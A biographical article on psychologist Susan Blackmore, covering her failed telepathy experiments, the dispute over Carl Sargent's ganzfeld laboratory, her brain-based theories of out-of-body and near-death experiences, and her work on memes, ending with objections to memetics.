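# Susan Blackmore's career: parapsychology, memes, consciousness and artificial intelligence

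## Oxford, Surrey and the failed search for telepathy, 1970 to 1980

Susan Blackmore (born 1951) is a British psychologist and writer whose career falls into four stages. In the 1970s she set out to prove telepathy was real, but found no evidence that satisfied her. From 1980 she worked mostly in Bristol as a sceptic, looking for ordinary explanations of out-of-body and near-death experiences. The third stage, when she wrote mainly about memes and consciousness, began with *The Meme Machine* (1999), her book on how ideas and habits evolve as people copy them. Since 2008 she has argued that digital technology is evolving by its own process.

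### How a test for telepathy works

Parapsychologists use the word psi for a supposed paranormal ability behind telepathy, clairvoyance and moving objects by thought. Parapsychology is the attempt to test it by experiment. Extrasensory perception (ESP) is the kind of psi that involves learning something without the known senses, whether from another person's mind (telepathy) or from a hidden object or distant event (clairvoyance). Mainstream science does not accept that psi exists, as Roberts notes in the doctoral thesis *A quantitative examination of ostensibly extrasensory experiences*.

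Nobody knows how ESP would work, so an experiment can only look for scores that luck would rarely produce. Suppose one person looks at a picture in a distant room and another tries to pick it out from a set of four. Someone with no information will average 5 correct choices, or hits, in 20 sessions. Luck alone will give 9 or more hits in about 4 of every 100 such experiments. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5 times in 100, so 9 hits would count as significant. By this standard, a researcher who runs 34 separate tests should expect one or two false alarms even if there is no ESP in any of them.

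### Oxford and the experience of November 1970

Blackmore went to St Hilda's College, Oxford, in 1970 to study physiology and psychology, and took her BA in 1973. By her first term she was running the student Psychical Research Society. She told Lewis in the interview *Susan Blackmore* that she had been only faintly interested in the paranormal before that.

On Sunday 8 November 1970, Blackmore had an out-of-body experience (OBE), in which a person seems to see the world from outside their body. She typed an account three days later and published it in *An Out-of-body Experience* (Blackmore, 2001). She had come from a Ouija board session, was very tired, and went up to a friend's room to smoke hashish. Blackmore (2008) retold the experience much later in *The Paranormal*, describing how she rushed down a dark tunnel towards a light until a friend asked where she was, and then seemed to be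 on the ceiling looking down. For more than two hours she seemed to fly over Oxford and far beyond it, and eventually she lost all sense of space, time and self.

She knew the occult term for this, astral projection, and assumed that her spirit had left her body. She took the experience as proof of life after death, telepathy and clairvoyance. It proved none of them, because a vivid experience of leaving the body does not test whether anyone can learn a fact without using the senses. In *Explaining out-of-body experiences* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2016), she wrote that she still did not know what had caused it, and suggested tiredness, the Ouija session and the cannabis as possible causes. She later came to think that during such experiences the brain builds a model of the world from memory and imagination. In 1970, though, she decided to become a parapsychologist and prove her lecturers wrong.

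### The memory theory and the Surrey experiments

Blackmore was unlikely to get a grant for research in parapsychology. She moved to the University of Surrey and took an MSc in 1974, with a thesis on the after-effects of stressful noise. The degree was in environmental psychology, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*, though some publishers' notes list it as parapsychology. She then paid for her PhD by teaching part-time in the architecture departments of two London polytechnics and at Surrey, where she organised a second-year option in parapsychology from 1975. Her students on that course were the subjects of most of her experiments.

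In *The Question Is*, a 1992 profile of herself, Blackmore described the theory she had wanted to test. It held that information about everything that ever happens remains stored "out there", in something like the occultists' Akashic Record, and that anyone could draw on it. Reaching an event directly was clairvoyance, reaching another person's thoughts was telepathy, and reaching one's own was memory, which made memory a special case of ESP. The physiology of memory was still obscure at the time, which left room for such a bold idea, and the theory could be tested. If ESP resembles memory, people's wrong guesses in an ESP test should confuse things that belong together, as slips of memory do, whereas if it resembles perception, they should confuse things that look alike. She also compared different kinds of target, such as words and pictures, and looked for a link between people's ESP scores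 and how well they remembered.

Blackmore carried out 29 experiments between October 1976 and December 1978 and published 21 of them in five papers. The count comes from *A Critical Examination of the Blackmore Psi Experiments* (1989) by Rick Berger, who worked at the Science Unlimited Research Foundation in Texas. He compared her unpublished thesis with the papers she drew from it, and his article is now the fullest description of her experiments.

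For the first experiment she sealed a picture, such as a caterpillar, in an envelope and gave her class a sheet of pictures to choose from. The sheet included the caterpillar, a butterfly, which is associated with it, and a train, which has the same shape. In her 1986 autobiography, *The Adventures of a Parapsychologist*, she wrote that her hundred students had picked none of the three more often than expected by chance. That account was inaccurate. In her 1981 journal paper she had reported significantly more errors of association than expected (p = 0.02), as the memory theory predicted. She set the result aside because of faults in the design, which was defensible. The whole class had guessed at the same order of targets, so a preference shared by many students could look like an effect, and the students had marked one another's answers. A second experiment a week later did not reproduce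 the finding.

After the classroom work produced no useful results, Blackmore looked for conditions that might suit ESP better. Another researcher had reported success with about 1,000 children, so she tested two groups of young children, 19 in one and 48 in the other, and found no overall effect. She had read Tarot cards for years and believed they worked, so she gave readings to students she knew. Their ratings of the readings produced a significant score, the largest effect in her thesis. She then learned that her statistics assumed independent ratings, and that the students' ratings were not independent because they knew one another. Two further experiments, one with strangers and one by post with people on another continent, gave chance results. In 1988 the statistician Betty Markwick reanalysed the first Tarot experiment with a method that suited its design and found that the result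 was still significant.

The last experiment, in December 1978, used the ganzfeld, a telepathy test in which the receiver lies with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise in the headphones, so that light and sound are uniform. Meanwhile, a sender looks at a picture. Afterwards the receiver ranks four pictures, including the sender's, by how well they match what came to mind. Guessing gives the right picture an average rank of 2.5. The average was exactly 2.5 in Blackmore's first 20 sessions and about 2.2 in 16 extra ones, a slightly better result but well within the range expected by chance.

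She concluded in the thesis, *Extrasensory Perception as a Cognitive Process* (1980), that chance explained her data best. By then she had also lost faith in the memory theory. She had learned from wider reading that it was not new, and it faced objections that she called "totally crushing". People and animals create the divisions between things, events and moments, and two things are similar only to a creature that treats them as similar. The theory needed these divisions and similarities to exist in the store itself, with nobody there to make them, so that a mind could find the right record. For the same reason, she later rejected the biologist Rupert Sheldrake's "morphic resonance", which also relies on similarity in nature. These arguments count against one account of how ESP might work but leave open whether it occurs.

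### The "psi-inhibitory" experimenter

Blackmore ended her thesis with two possible explanations. Either ESP never happens, or it does and something about the conditions, the subjects or the experimenter had prevented it. Other parapsychologists favoured the experimenter as the explanation and called her "psi-inhibitory", which Blackmore said meant that she got no results because she did not believe strongly enough.

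The charge rests on the puzzle of why some parapsychologists repeatedly report success while others, using much the same method, report none. One ordinary explanation is that a warm, confident experimenter may put subjects at ease. Another is that experimenters affect the outcome through their own psi. Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research* includes the possibility that an experimenter blocks the participant's psi. Under this second explanation, no failed experiment by a doubter could count as evidence against psi. Blackmore did not dismiss it, however, and conceded in 1983 that if the experimenter's beliefs matter, her later experiments "never stood a chance".

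To test the charge, she needed a partner with good results. Carl Sargent, at Cambridge, had some of the best ganzfeld scores anywhere. The two hoped to run sessions in which each would act as experimenter with the same subjects and the same procedure, so that any difference in scores would point to the experimenter. The Society for Psychical Research (SPR), a British body founded in 1882 to study paranormal claims, paid her expenses for a planned month, but she stayed only eight days, from 22 to 30 November 1979. Her published report (Blackmore, 1987) describes only her observation of Sargent's own sessions. She wrote that everyone in the laboratory probably knew she was sceptical, yet six of the first ten laboratory sessions were hits. If those hits were genuine, they are evidence that a sceptic's presence does not suppress psi.

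### The dispute over Carl Sargent's laboratory

A long quarrel followed over whether the results were genuine. During her visit, Blackmore watched 12 sessions at the laboratory. Six were hits, where chance predicts three, and chance alone would produce at least six about one time in 18. She judged that the design ruled out any leak of information through the ordinary senses, since the sender sat in another building and the receiver judged from a duplicate set of pictures. Her doubts were about how the team chose the target.

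A pile of 20 sealed envelopes lay on the office desk, five for each of the letters A to D. Someone used random-number tables to draw one, and its letter decided which of the four pictures the sender would look at. After the session, the experimenter refilled the pile from desk drawers that held spare envelopes sorted by letter. Anyone who took the session's envelope from a drawer instead of the pile would know the target in advance, so Blackmore began counting the envelopes in the drawers.

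Between sessions 8 and 9, two envelopes left the drawers when only one should have. The extra one was a B, and B was the target in session 9. Sargent had done the random selection for that session, although he had no official part in it. He then joined the judging and, in Blackmore's view, pushed the subject towards picture B. The team later found that someone had added up the marks wrongly and that the session should not have counted as a hit. While Sargent was away ill, Blackmore and his colleague Trevor Harley opened the pile. It held an extra B, as she had predicted, but also an extra A, and a C and a D were missing. They found five stray envelopes around the office.

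Sargent denied any deception. He told Blackmore he had removed a B because it was bent and someone might recognise it; Harley then remembered having heard this before. Sargent said the stray envelopes were left over from an earlier experiment, an explanation Harley had previously thought very unlikely. He argued that mistakes in refilling the pile could have raised the hit rate by 3 per cent at most, and the rate was about 45 per cent. Blackmore left a report with the SPR in January 1980 and waited for Sargent to publish his own version, but he did not. He also refused requests for his raw data, including official ones from the Parapsychological Association, the field's professional body. A committee of the association began investigating the case in 1984. It found too little evidence to call his procedures unethical, but reprimanded him for failing to respond.

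The SPR's journal published her report in 1987 alongside replies. Harley and Gerald Matthews, another member of the team, argued that her idea of cheating was so loose that any error would confirm it. Their own hypothesis predicted a miss in session 9, a short session with an introverted subject, so a cheat who produced a hit there would have undermined his own experiment. The targets in one series of 26 sessions were 7 As, 7 Bs, 5 Cs and 7 Ds, which shows no sign of a loaded pile. Sargent recalled that in session 7 he had pressed a subject to consider the wrong picture. Psi Encyclopedia's *Susan J Blackmore* also records his objection that Blackmore had spent an afternoon of her visit going through his data. In Psi Encyclopedia's *Blackmore-Sargent Controversy*, the parapsychologist Chris Roe judges her evidence circumstantial and thinks it depends on several methods of cheating at once,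 some of which contradict each other.

Blackmore showed that Sargent's team did not always follow its own published procedure and that at least one recorded hit was an error, but she did not establish fraud. These problems were serious because the team's experiments made up nine of the 28 studies in the main ganzfeld database of the time. The even spread of targets resolves the suspicion of a biased pile, but not the suspicion that someone took known envelopes from the drawers, which only the raw data could have settled.

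Blackmore's verdict on Sargent has hardened over the years without new evidence to support the change. In 1987 she wrote that there was still doubt about the right explanation. In *A note on the Sargent affair* she called his published results "worthless", and in the *Skeptical Inquirer* she wrote that he had "almost certainly cheated" in one trial. Roe is right that the material does not support so firm a conclusion. In the note she also named her visit to Cambridge as the most crucial experience in her change of opinion. Yet in *The Elusive Open Mind*, her 1987 essay for the *Skeptical Inquirer*, she put the decision a year before the visit, after the last Tarot experiment in November 1978, when she concluded that she would probably never find psi. Both accounts can be true, since her own failures had persuaded her that she would not find psi herself, and she lost confidence at Cambridge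 in the people who said they had found it.

### Berger's critique and her reply

Berger disputed both the ten years and the word "negative" in the subtitle of *The Elusive Open Mind*, "Ten Years of Negative Research in Parapsychology". Almost all the psi experiments behind Blackmore's claim took place within 26 months. When he put this to her in 1987, she answered that she had never claimed ten years of experiments on psi. She said she meant ten years of research on the paranormal in general, including OBEs and reports of poltergeists, though the subtitle did not make that clear.

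His larger complaint was that Blackmore discarded experiments with significant results because of their flaws, but kept equally flawed experiments with chance results as evidence against psi. In one published paper she left out a significant correlation that appears in her thesis and ran against the hypothesis she was testing. In two papers she changed the order of the experiments, so that a "main" study appeared to build on trials that came after it. She also told sceptical readers that only 2 of her 34 "independent" significance tests had succeeded, about what chance would give, although she had written in her thesis that not all of them were independent.

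Blackmore had already argued in her thesis that careless marking or a chance to cheat can create a false success but is unlikely to leave every score at the chance level. This partial defence is fair for those faults, but Berger answered that other faults hide real effects, and small samples are the clearest example. Blackmore's ganzfeld study had 36 sessions. If telepathy had raised the true hit rate from one in four to one in three, a study of that size scored by direct hits would have missed it about seven times in ten.

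Berger also saw patterns in the data that looked to him like psi, and later argued that 30 per cent of the experiments had reported significant results. But in 1989 he wrote that the experiments were too flawed for anyone to draw a conclusion from them, positive or negative. In her reply, published that year in the same journal and quoted in the Psi Encyclopedia, Blackmore agreed that "one cannot draw conclusions about the reality of psi based on these experiments". This means she cannot claim her own laboratory work as evidence against telepathy, but it does not affect her reason for giving up the search, which was that each time she got a promising result and tried again, it went away.

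## Sceptical research and teaching in Bristol, 1980 to 2001

After her doctorate, Blackmore spent less time asking whether psi exists and more time asking why people have the experiences that persuade them it does, beginning with her own. She had been stunned by how clear and real her experience that night in Oxford felt, and in her 1992 profile she called psi a "red herring" that had distracted her from explaining why it felt that way.

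For years Blackmore worked without a permanent job. She spent a few months of 1980 as a temporary research fellow at the University of Utrecht's parapsychology laboratory, in the Netherlands, and then won the Perrott-Warrick Studentship in Psychical Research to study OBEs. Her CV lists a visiting fellowship at the University of Bristol's Brain and Perception Laboratory from 1980 to 1988, then part-time teaching at Bristol, where she ran a third-year course on the psychology of consciousness, and at Bath. She did much of her academic work unpaid, although most people assumed she had a regular post at Bristol. She earned her living from writing, broadcasting and part-time lecturing while she brought up two children. In 1992 she took her "first real job", as a senior lecturer in psychology at the University of the West of England (UWE), also in Bristol. She became a reader, a rank just below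 professor, in 1998 and left in 2001.

### The out-of-body experience as a model of reality

Blackmore developed her theory of out-of-body experiences (OBEs) for her book *Beyond the Body* (1982) and set it out again in the article *Are Out-of-Body Experiences Evidence for Survival?* (1983). She defined an OBE only by how it seems to the person having it, which does not settle whether anything leaves the body. If people told her they had flown over St Paul's Cathedral, she believed they had had that experience, but not that anything had flown over the cathedral.

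Blackmore doubted that anything could leave the body during an out-of-body experience (OBE). Whatever left would have to move about, perceive its surroundings and send the information back. To see, it would have to absorb light, and then other people should be able to see it. Most reports also didn't match the occultists' picture of a second body tied to the first by a silver cord. Only about 20 per cent of people with OBEs described a second body, and fewer than 5 per cent described anything like a cord. Blackmore had seen a cord herself, but wondered whether she saw it only because she expected to.

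The evidence that people could see distant things during an OBE did not persuade her either. The American psychologist Charles Tart ran the best-known experiment in the 1960s. He put a five-digit number on a shelf above the bed of a woman he called Miss Z, and she read it correctly on her fourth attempt. No later subject matched this, and Miss Z might have seen the number normally, because it was in the same room. When a Canadian architect told Blackmore that he had visited part of Fulham, in London, while out of his body, she checked and found no houses there like those he described.

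Her alternative starts from ordinary perception, in which the brain uses the senses to build a model of the surroundings with the body in it. The brain also holds memories, plans and daydreams, so it needs some way to tell which model represents the world outside. Blackmore proposed that it treats the most stable one as real. The model from the senses is normally far more stable than the others, because new input keeps confirming it.

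Near sleep, under great stress or close to death, that input may fade or become confused. The brain then uses memory to work out where the person is. People often remember scenes from above, as many will find if they recall their last walk along a beach. If this bird's-eye view becomes the most stable model, it will seem real, as the most stable model always does. When the senses recover, the model based on them immediately replaces it, which would explain why many OBEs end with a sudden return to the body.

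Blackmore's tests of the theory's predictions gave mixed results. As she recalled in a 2009 postscript to *A psychological theory of the out-of-body experience*, people who had had OBEs were more likely to remember their dreams as if watching from outside, and could more easily switch viewpoints in imagination. But they were no more likely to remember real events from an outside viewpoint, although the theory relies on such memories. Two student surveys also found no link between OBEs and the ability to form mental images. According to Psi Encyclopedia, she admitted that this seemed to weaken her case. The positive findings came mainly from what people reported about themselves after their OBEs, so it is also possible that having an OBE changes how a person dreams and imagines.

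Neurology provided stronger support for Blackmore's theory. In 2002 Olaf Blanke and his colleagues repeatedly induced OBEs in an epilepsy patient by electrically stimulating the right angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. They suggested that OBEs occur when the brain fails to combine information about touch, body position and balance. Blackmore wrote that she could never have predicted the location, but that the finding otherwise fitted her theory. By then she had doubts about her original wording, because newer theories treated seeing as something a person does rather than as the contents of a mental model. She returned to the subject in her book *Seeing Myself* (2017).

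### The tunnel, the light and the life review

Blackmore extended the theory to near-death experiences in *Dying to Live* (1993). The first chapter contrasts the view that these experiences are glimpses of an afterlife with the view that the dying brain produces them. Supporters of both views point out that the experiences are similar across countries and centuries, which they attribute either to people visiting the same place or to people having similar brains.

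She had already tested a third idea, popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that the tunnel and the light are memories of being born. If so, people born by Caesarean section should not have the same experiences. Blackmore surveyed 190 people born normally and 36 born by Caesarean, and reported the result in *Near-Death Experiences* (1991), an article for the *Skeptical Inquirer*. In both groups, about 36 per cent had experienced a tunnel and about 29 per cent an OBE. She was also dissatisfied with the claim that NDEs are "just hallucinations", because it does not explain why people see tunnels rather than, say, gates.

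Her explanation of the tunnel depends on the visual cortex having many cells for the centre of what a person sees and few for the edges. Some brain cells normally suppress the activity of others. A shortage of oxygen can weaken this control, which is called disinhibition, and cells then fire at random. Because so many of them represent the centre, the result should look like a bright patch that fades into darkness.

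Blackmore worked on this idea with Tom Troscianko, a researcher in the same Bristol laboratory who was then her husband. They programmed a computer to scatter dots of light in the same proportions, dense in the middle and sparse at the edges, and then to keep adding more. The screen showed a dark, speckled tunnel with a white light at the end, which grew until it filled the screen. A person who saw a light expand like this would probably feel that they were moving towards it. The simulation shows what random firing would look like, but not that it happens in people close to death. Blackmore suggested testing the idea with blind people. Those blinded by damage to the eyes should still see tunnels, while those blinded by damage to the visual cortex should not. Nobody had tried this by 1991.

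She explained the life review in a similar way. Electrical stimulation of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, can make people feel they are reliving memories. Random firing there might revive scenes from a person's life, which would seem real if the senses provided nothing more stable. Endorphins, the body's own painkillers, make such firing more likely and might also account for the feeling of peace. In her encyclopedia entry *Near-Death Experiences*, Blackmore described a cancer patient whose pleasant experience turned to horror when doctors gave him naloxone, a drug that blocks endorphins. She called this evidence circumstantial.

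Blackmore thought that the feeling of being a continuous person is also a model built by the brain, and that near death this model can collapse while experience continues. She thought that someone who has been through this may be less attached to their own plans and possessions, which could explain why many people are less materialistic and less afraid of death after a near-death experience.

### The objection from accurate perception

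Other researchers argue that some people near death have seen things they could not have learned through the senses. Michael Sabom, an American cardiologist, reported in 1982 that patients who seemed unconscious, with their eyes closed, had correctly described how the needles moved on monitoring equipment. He asked other heart patients to imagine a resuscitation, and their descriptions were less accurate. Blackmore replied that the comparison was unfair, because people being resuscitated can often feel and hear what the staff are doing. Hearing is the last sense to go, and people easily turn sounds into pictures. She accepted that hearing could not reveal the position of a needle, and wrote that "if Sabom is right I am wrong".

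One of the letters she received shows how difficult such cases are to judge. A woman remembered watching her own spinal operation from above and hearing someone say that the surgeon was about to go to Portugal on a fishing holiday. The hospital later confirmed that he had gone, but the remark was made aloud in the room, so she may have heard it in the ordinary way.

Pehlivanova and Greyson's chapter *Near-Death Experiences*, in the 2025 collection *On the Banks of the River Styx*, gives a recent version of the objection. They cite a review of 93 published cases by the researcher Janice Holden. In 38 per cent of them, independent sources such as medical staff or records had confirmed what the patient described. People are less likely to publish accounts that turn out to be wrong, as Holden acknowledged, so this figure is not a success rate. Pehlivanova and Greyson answer that any confirmed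 perception during cardiac arrest should cast serious doubt on brain-based explanations.

They are right that a single sound case would be enough. Blackmore had made a similar point in 1983, when she wrote that a complex experience with paranormally acquired information, at a time of little or no brain activity, would "strongly challenge" any purely psychological theory. The dispute is about whether any case meets that standard. In the most famous case, a patient called Maria was said to have seen a shoe on a high ledge of a Seattle hospital. Blackmore pointed out that the only account came from the social worker who found the shoe. She thought that hidden targets in operating theatres might settle the question.

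The Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel and his colleagues raised another objection in 2001. They reported that only 18 per cent of 344 resuscitated heart patients had had an NDE, and argued that most would have had one if a lack of oxygen caused the experience. Braithwaite (2008), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of the Dying Brain*, replied that the team had not measured oxygen levels in the brain, and that an afterlife would not explain the 18 per cent either. He added that Blackmore's theory rests on disinhibition, which has many possible causes, and that where oxygen is involved, the speed of the loss matters more than its extent. This answers van Lommel but makes the theory harder to test, because an NDE in a patient with normal oxygen levels is no longer evidence against it.

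Pehlivanova and Greyson also question the evidence from brain stimulation. They say patients in such studies still saw the room from inside their bodies and knew the experience was an illusion, unlike people who have OBEs near death. Blackmore conceded that none of the mechanisms she listed could explain the whole NDE. Her explanation of the tunnel is the most precise part of her theory, while her accounts of the life review and the loss of self are closer to informed guesses.

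### Probability and belief in the paranormal

Blackmore also wanted to know why so many people believe in ESP. In her postal survey of Bristol residents, 36 per cent said they believed in it, and 44 per cent of those gave their own experience as the main reason. She suspected that some of them were misjudging coincidences. Someone who dreams of a car crash and sees one the next day may decide that the dream was psychic if they underestimate how likely such a coincidence is.

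Blackmore and Troscianko (1985), in *Belief in the paranormal*, tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 50 schoolgirls worked through four kinds of probability problem on a computer. One asked whether a coin was biased, given results such as 15 heads in 20 tosses. Believers were significantly worse than disbelievers at taking the number of tosses into account, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other three kinds of problem. In the second experiment, with 100 students, the difference on the coin problem disappeared, but believers and disbelievers differed on a set of sampling questions, on which the two groups of schoolgirls had scored about the same.

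In the third experiment, 100 volunteers watched a coin on a screen flip between heads and tails and tried to stop it on a chosen side by releasing a button. Good timing helped in half of the runs, but a random delay made it useless in the rest. Believers felt more in control in both kinds of run, although they did no better.

Partway through, Blackmore and Troscianko added a question asking the last 53 volunteers how many hits out of 20 they would expect with their eyes shut. The right answer is 10. Disbelievers said 9.6 on average and believers 7.9. The researchers called this the "chance baseline shift". A person who expects 8 hits and gets 10 seems to have beaten chance, and may put the difference down to psi. The researchers described this explanation as tentative and noted that volunteers might have misunderstood the question.

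In her 1992 profile, Blackmore wrote that the prediction had "largely held", and that this work gave her a sense of progress she had never had in the search for psi. A much larger study then produced evidence against it. In March 1994 the *Daily Telegraph* printed a questionnaire with ten statements of the kind a psychic might make, such as "I have a cat" or "There is someone called Jack in my family". Readers marked which were true of them and guessed how many would be true of a stranger. In *A Newspaper Survey*, Blackmore (1997) predicted that people would guess too low, and that believers would do so more than others.

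The 6,238 replies showed the opposite. On average, readers said 2.4 of the statements were true of themselves and guessed that 3.6 would be true of a stranger. Believers' guesses were on average 1.17 higher than their own totals and non-believers' were 1.12 higher, so the two groups barely differed. Blackmore concluded that misjudging probability was unlikely to be an important cause of belief in the paranormal. The survey did not repeat the coin experiment, and its respondents were newspaper readers who chose to reply. But it was far larger than that experiment and closer to what happens when someone visits a psychic.

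It also suggested a different explanation. Believers said that more of the statements were true of themselves (2.56 against 2.23), so they would probably find more to agree with in a psychic's reading. The original idea still has some support, because Prike, Arnold and Williamson later found, in *The relationship between anomalistic belief, misperception of chance and the base rate fallacy*, that people with stronger paranormal beliefs did worse on problems about chance.

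### Between the parapsychologists and the sceptics

Throughout this period Blackmore belonged to organisations on both sides. She joined the council of the SPR in 1981 and edited its newsletter for most of the following decade. She became a fellow of the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP), an American sceptics' organisation, in 1988 and joined its executive council in 1991. People on each side told her to leave the other. She thought neither body lived up to its ideals, and wrote in the 1992 profile that if there was a battle, she did not want to win or lose it. According to her CV, she served on both governing bodies until 1996.

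Blackmore was also less certain about the evidence than her reputation suggested. Around 1990 the parapsychologist Charles Honorton reported significant results from a ganzfeld experiment largely run by computer, which left less room for human error. In the same profile she wrote that the methods seemed very well controlled and that such findings were "at least enough to make me sit up and think".

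By 1996 Blackmore was more doubtful. Honorton and the psychologist Daryl Bem had published the new results in a leading psychology journal, together with a review of earlier studies. She complained that the review included Sargent's studies but did not mention the dispute over them. Her complaint was reasonable, but problems in Cambridge could not explain results from a different laboratory with a different procedure. In *Do you believe in psychic phenomena?* (1996), an article for *Times Higher Education*, she said that the only honest response to the ganzfeld was "I don't know". In *What Can the Paranormal Teach Us About Consciousness?* (2001), she changed this to "I don't know but I doubt it". She admitted that her own experience had biased her.

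She continued to run experiments on psi at UWE. In one, published in 1997 with her colleague Nick Rose, 33 people saw some objects on slides and only imagined others. Half of the imagined objects, chosen at random, were also hidden targets in a clairvoyance test. People later wrongly remembered seeing the targets significantly more often than the other imagined objects, which looked like evidence of psi. According to Psi Encyclopedia, the effect did not appear when Blackmore and Rose repeated the experiment.

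### Leaving parapsychology

Blackmore announced that she was leaving psychical research in *Into the Unknown*, a short article in *New Scientist* on 4 November 2000, and explained why more fully in *Why I have given up* (2001). She had decided some years earlier, when a friend sent her a large packet of papers on the American government's research into "remote viewing", or clairvoyance at a distance. She felt she could not give an opinion without reading them, and realised she did not want to read them. In 1998 she gave the SPR a lecture called "Why I must give up psychical research", but she was still testing psychic claims in 1999.

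The essay describes some of those last investigations. A student brought her an object that he believed aliens had implanted in his mouth, and an electron microscope showed that it was dental filling. A man who said he could predict horse races made 210 predictions for simulated races with ten horses each. He was right 21 times, the number expected from guessing, but remained certain of his ability.

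She and Rose also tested a "bio-electric shield", a pendant that supposedly protected its wearer from stress and radiation. Six women wore real shields and six wore fakes. The maker and the British distributor then studied measurements of the women's strength and mood and tried to identify the six who had worn real shields. They got four right, one more than expected by chance, and immediately began to explain why the other results had gone wrong. Blackmore had expected to expose a fraud, but decided that the maker and distributor sincerely believed in their product.

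She gave up partly because she had found no convincing sign of psi in all those years, and because other people's celebrated results had repeatedly collapsed. In the 2001 article on consciousness, she gave the example of Samuel Soal, a London mathematician whose telepathy experiments convinced a generation of researchers before a reanalysis showed that he had cheated. Such failures justify low expectations of new claims, though they cannot show that every claim is false.

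Blackmore also stopped investigating because she was tired, but she was inconsistent about how much this mattered. In *New Scientist* she wrote that "perhaps the real reason" was that she was too tired, most of all of working to keep an open mind. In the longer essay she called her weariness with the old arguments "trivial and selfish", and said the "more serious reason" was that she no longer believed in a world of souls and telepathy, or expected the paranormal to answer her questions about the self and how to live. She now looked for answers in meditation and in research on evolution, memes and consciousness. She was glad that other people were continuing the search, and promised to be "back like a shot" if one of them found a way to demonstrate psi.

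## Memes, consciousness and freelance work from 1999

In the mid-1990s Blackmore spent several months in bed with chronic fatigue. She told Tam Hunt in the podcast *Rainbow Hair and Consciousness* that by the time she could get up, she had planned a book about memes. In 1996, still needing a wheelchair at airports, she travelled to a conference on consciousness in Tucson, Arizona, hoping to ask the American philosopher Daniel Dennett about the idea. He encouraged her to write the book. At the conference she also realised that consciousness was the other problem she had been struggling with, and she has worked on both subjects ever since.

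### Replicators and memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that evolution happens, with or without genes, whenever copying produces slightly different versions of a piece of information and some versions leave more copies than others. Dawkins called this principle universal Darwinism and information that evolves this way a replicator. Genes are the best-known replicator, and he offered culture as a second example. People copy tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots from one another, alter them by accident or on purpose, and pass on some more than others.

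Blackmore defines a meme as whatever one person copies from another. In her 2010 debate chapter, *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, she used the bicycle to show what the definition excludes. The design of a bicycle and the practice of riding one are both memes, because people copy them from others. The skill of balancing is not a meme, because each rider has to learn it alone. Laughter is not one either, because hearing someone laugh only triggers a behavior the listener already had.

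Replicators are "selfish" only in the sense that they spread if something copies them, whether or not the copying benefits anyone. A chain letter spreads because it contains an instruction to copy it and a promise or a threat. Most memes are more useful, and Blackmore counts languages, financial institutions and science among them. But if memes are replicators, a habit can become common without helping the people who have it or their genes.

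### How imitation could have shaped the brain

The human brain is about three times as big, relative to body weight, as the brains of the great apes. It uses a lot of energy, and the size of a baby's head makes birth dangerous. According to most theories, large brains evolved despite these drawbacks because they made people better at finding food or living in groups. In *The Meme Machine*, Blackmore (1999) proposed that imitation was the cause. She gave a worked example in *The Power of Memes* (2000), an article for *Scientific American*.

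Suppose that about two and a half million years ago some of our ancestors became able to copy almost any behaviour they saw. One of them learns to make fire, and others copy it. Those who copy well are more likely to survive, so genes for the larger brains that imitation requires become more common. Many biologists could accept the argument so far.

But people who can copy anything will also copy useless things, such as an exhausting rain dance. A new dance can spread through a group within a single generation. Natural selection would need many generations to produce an inborn dislike of it, and by then the group would have taken up something else. Genes can provide only a general tendency, such as a preference for copying the best imitators and having children with them. In a group that admires dancing, the best imitators will include the best dancers, and their children will inherit brains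 that are good at dancing. Blackmore called this process, in which a fashion influences which genes succeed, "memetic drive".

She explained language in the same way. A shout can reach more people than a gesture, which reaches only those who are looking. People can also copy sounds more accurately when they consist of distinct units, such as words. Spoken words would therefore have spread at the expense of other signals. People who were good at copying them would have gained status and mates, and human brains would eventually have become specialised for speech.

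The biologist E. O. Wilson had said that genes keep culture "on a leash", meaning that natural selection eventually corrects any culture that harms reproduction. Researchers in gene–culture coevolution, the main rival to memetics, agree with Blackmore that culture can change genes. Dairy farming, for example, spread the genes that let adults digest milk. But that single change helped the people who had it. Blackmore makes the much stronger claim that memes shaped the whole design of the brain, including its taste for music, ritual and art, whether or not these were useful. Her example shows that this could happen, but not that useless fashions ever lasted long enough, or mattered enough to survival, to do so.

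The last chapters of the book apply the theory to the self. Blackmore used the word "memeplex" for a group of memes that spread better together than apart, and religions are her main example. She described the self as "the ultimate memeplex". On this view, the feeling of being someone inside the head who has beliefs and makes decisions is an illusion that persists because it helps memes to spread. Blackmore therefore rejected Dawkins's claim that humans alone can rebel against their replicators, because she thought there was no self that could rebel.

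### The objections and her replies

In his foreword, Dawkins said that any theory "deserves to be given its best shot" and that Blackmore had done this for the meme. He added that he did not know whether people would judge her too ambitious, and many reviewers did. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Meme Machine* (1999) called her case "cogent--if not wholly persuasive", and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould told Time that the meme was a "meaningless metaphor".

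One complaint was that nobody can say how big a meme is. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that thought does not come in grains. Blackmore had already listed this problem in her book, and in 2010 she answered that the size depends on what people copy. They buy posters of a single Monet painting, but they do not copy a whole gallery or one blob of pink paint. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks memes must come in fixed units, but it leaves the definition very broad. The anthropologist Robert Aunger wrote in *What's the matter with memes?* that "if memes explain everything, then they explain nothing", and complained that Blackmore used them to account for nearly everything interesting in human evolution.

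Aunger also asked for proof that memes exist. Blackmore argued in *The meme's eye view* that none was needed, because people obviously copy things, and that the real question was whether the concept had scientific value. In 2010 she illustrated the difference between existing and being scientifically useful with "plemes", her invented word for city streets with plane trees. Plemes exist and anyone could count them, but a science of plemes would probably discover nothing. She accepted that memetics might prove equally pointless.

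The objection about accuracy is more serious. The anthropologist Dan Sperber imagined a chain of people, each copying the previous person's drawing. If the first drawing is a scribble, it changes a little with every copy. If it is a slightly crooked five-pointed star, it stays a star, because people recognise the shape and draw the star they already know instead of copying the drawing. Aunger thinks conversation works in much the same way. Listeners have to work out what a speaker means from words that are often not enough, as when someone says "I love your hairdo" and means the opposite. He adds that in experiments where people pass messages along, the content quickly decays.

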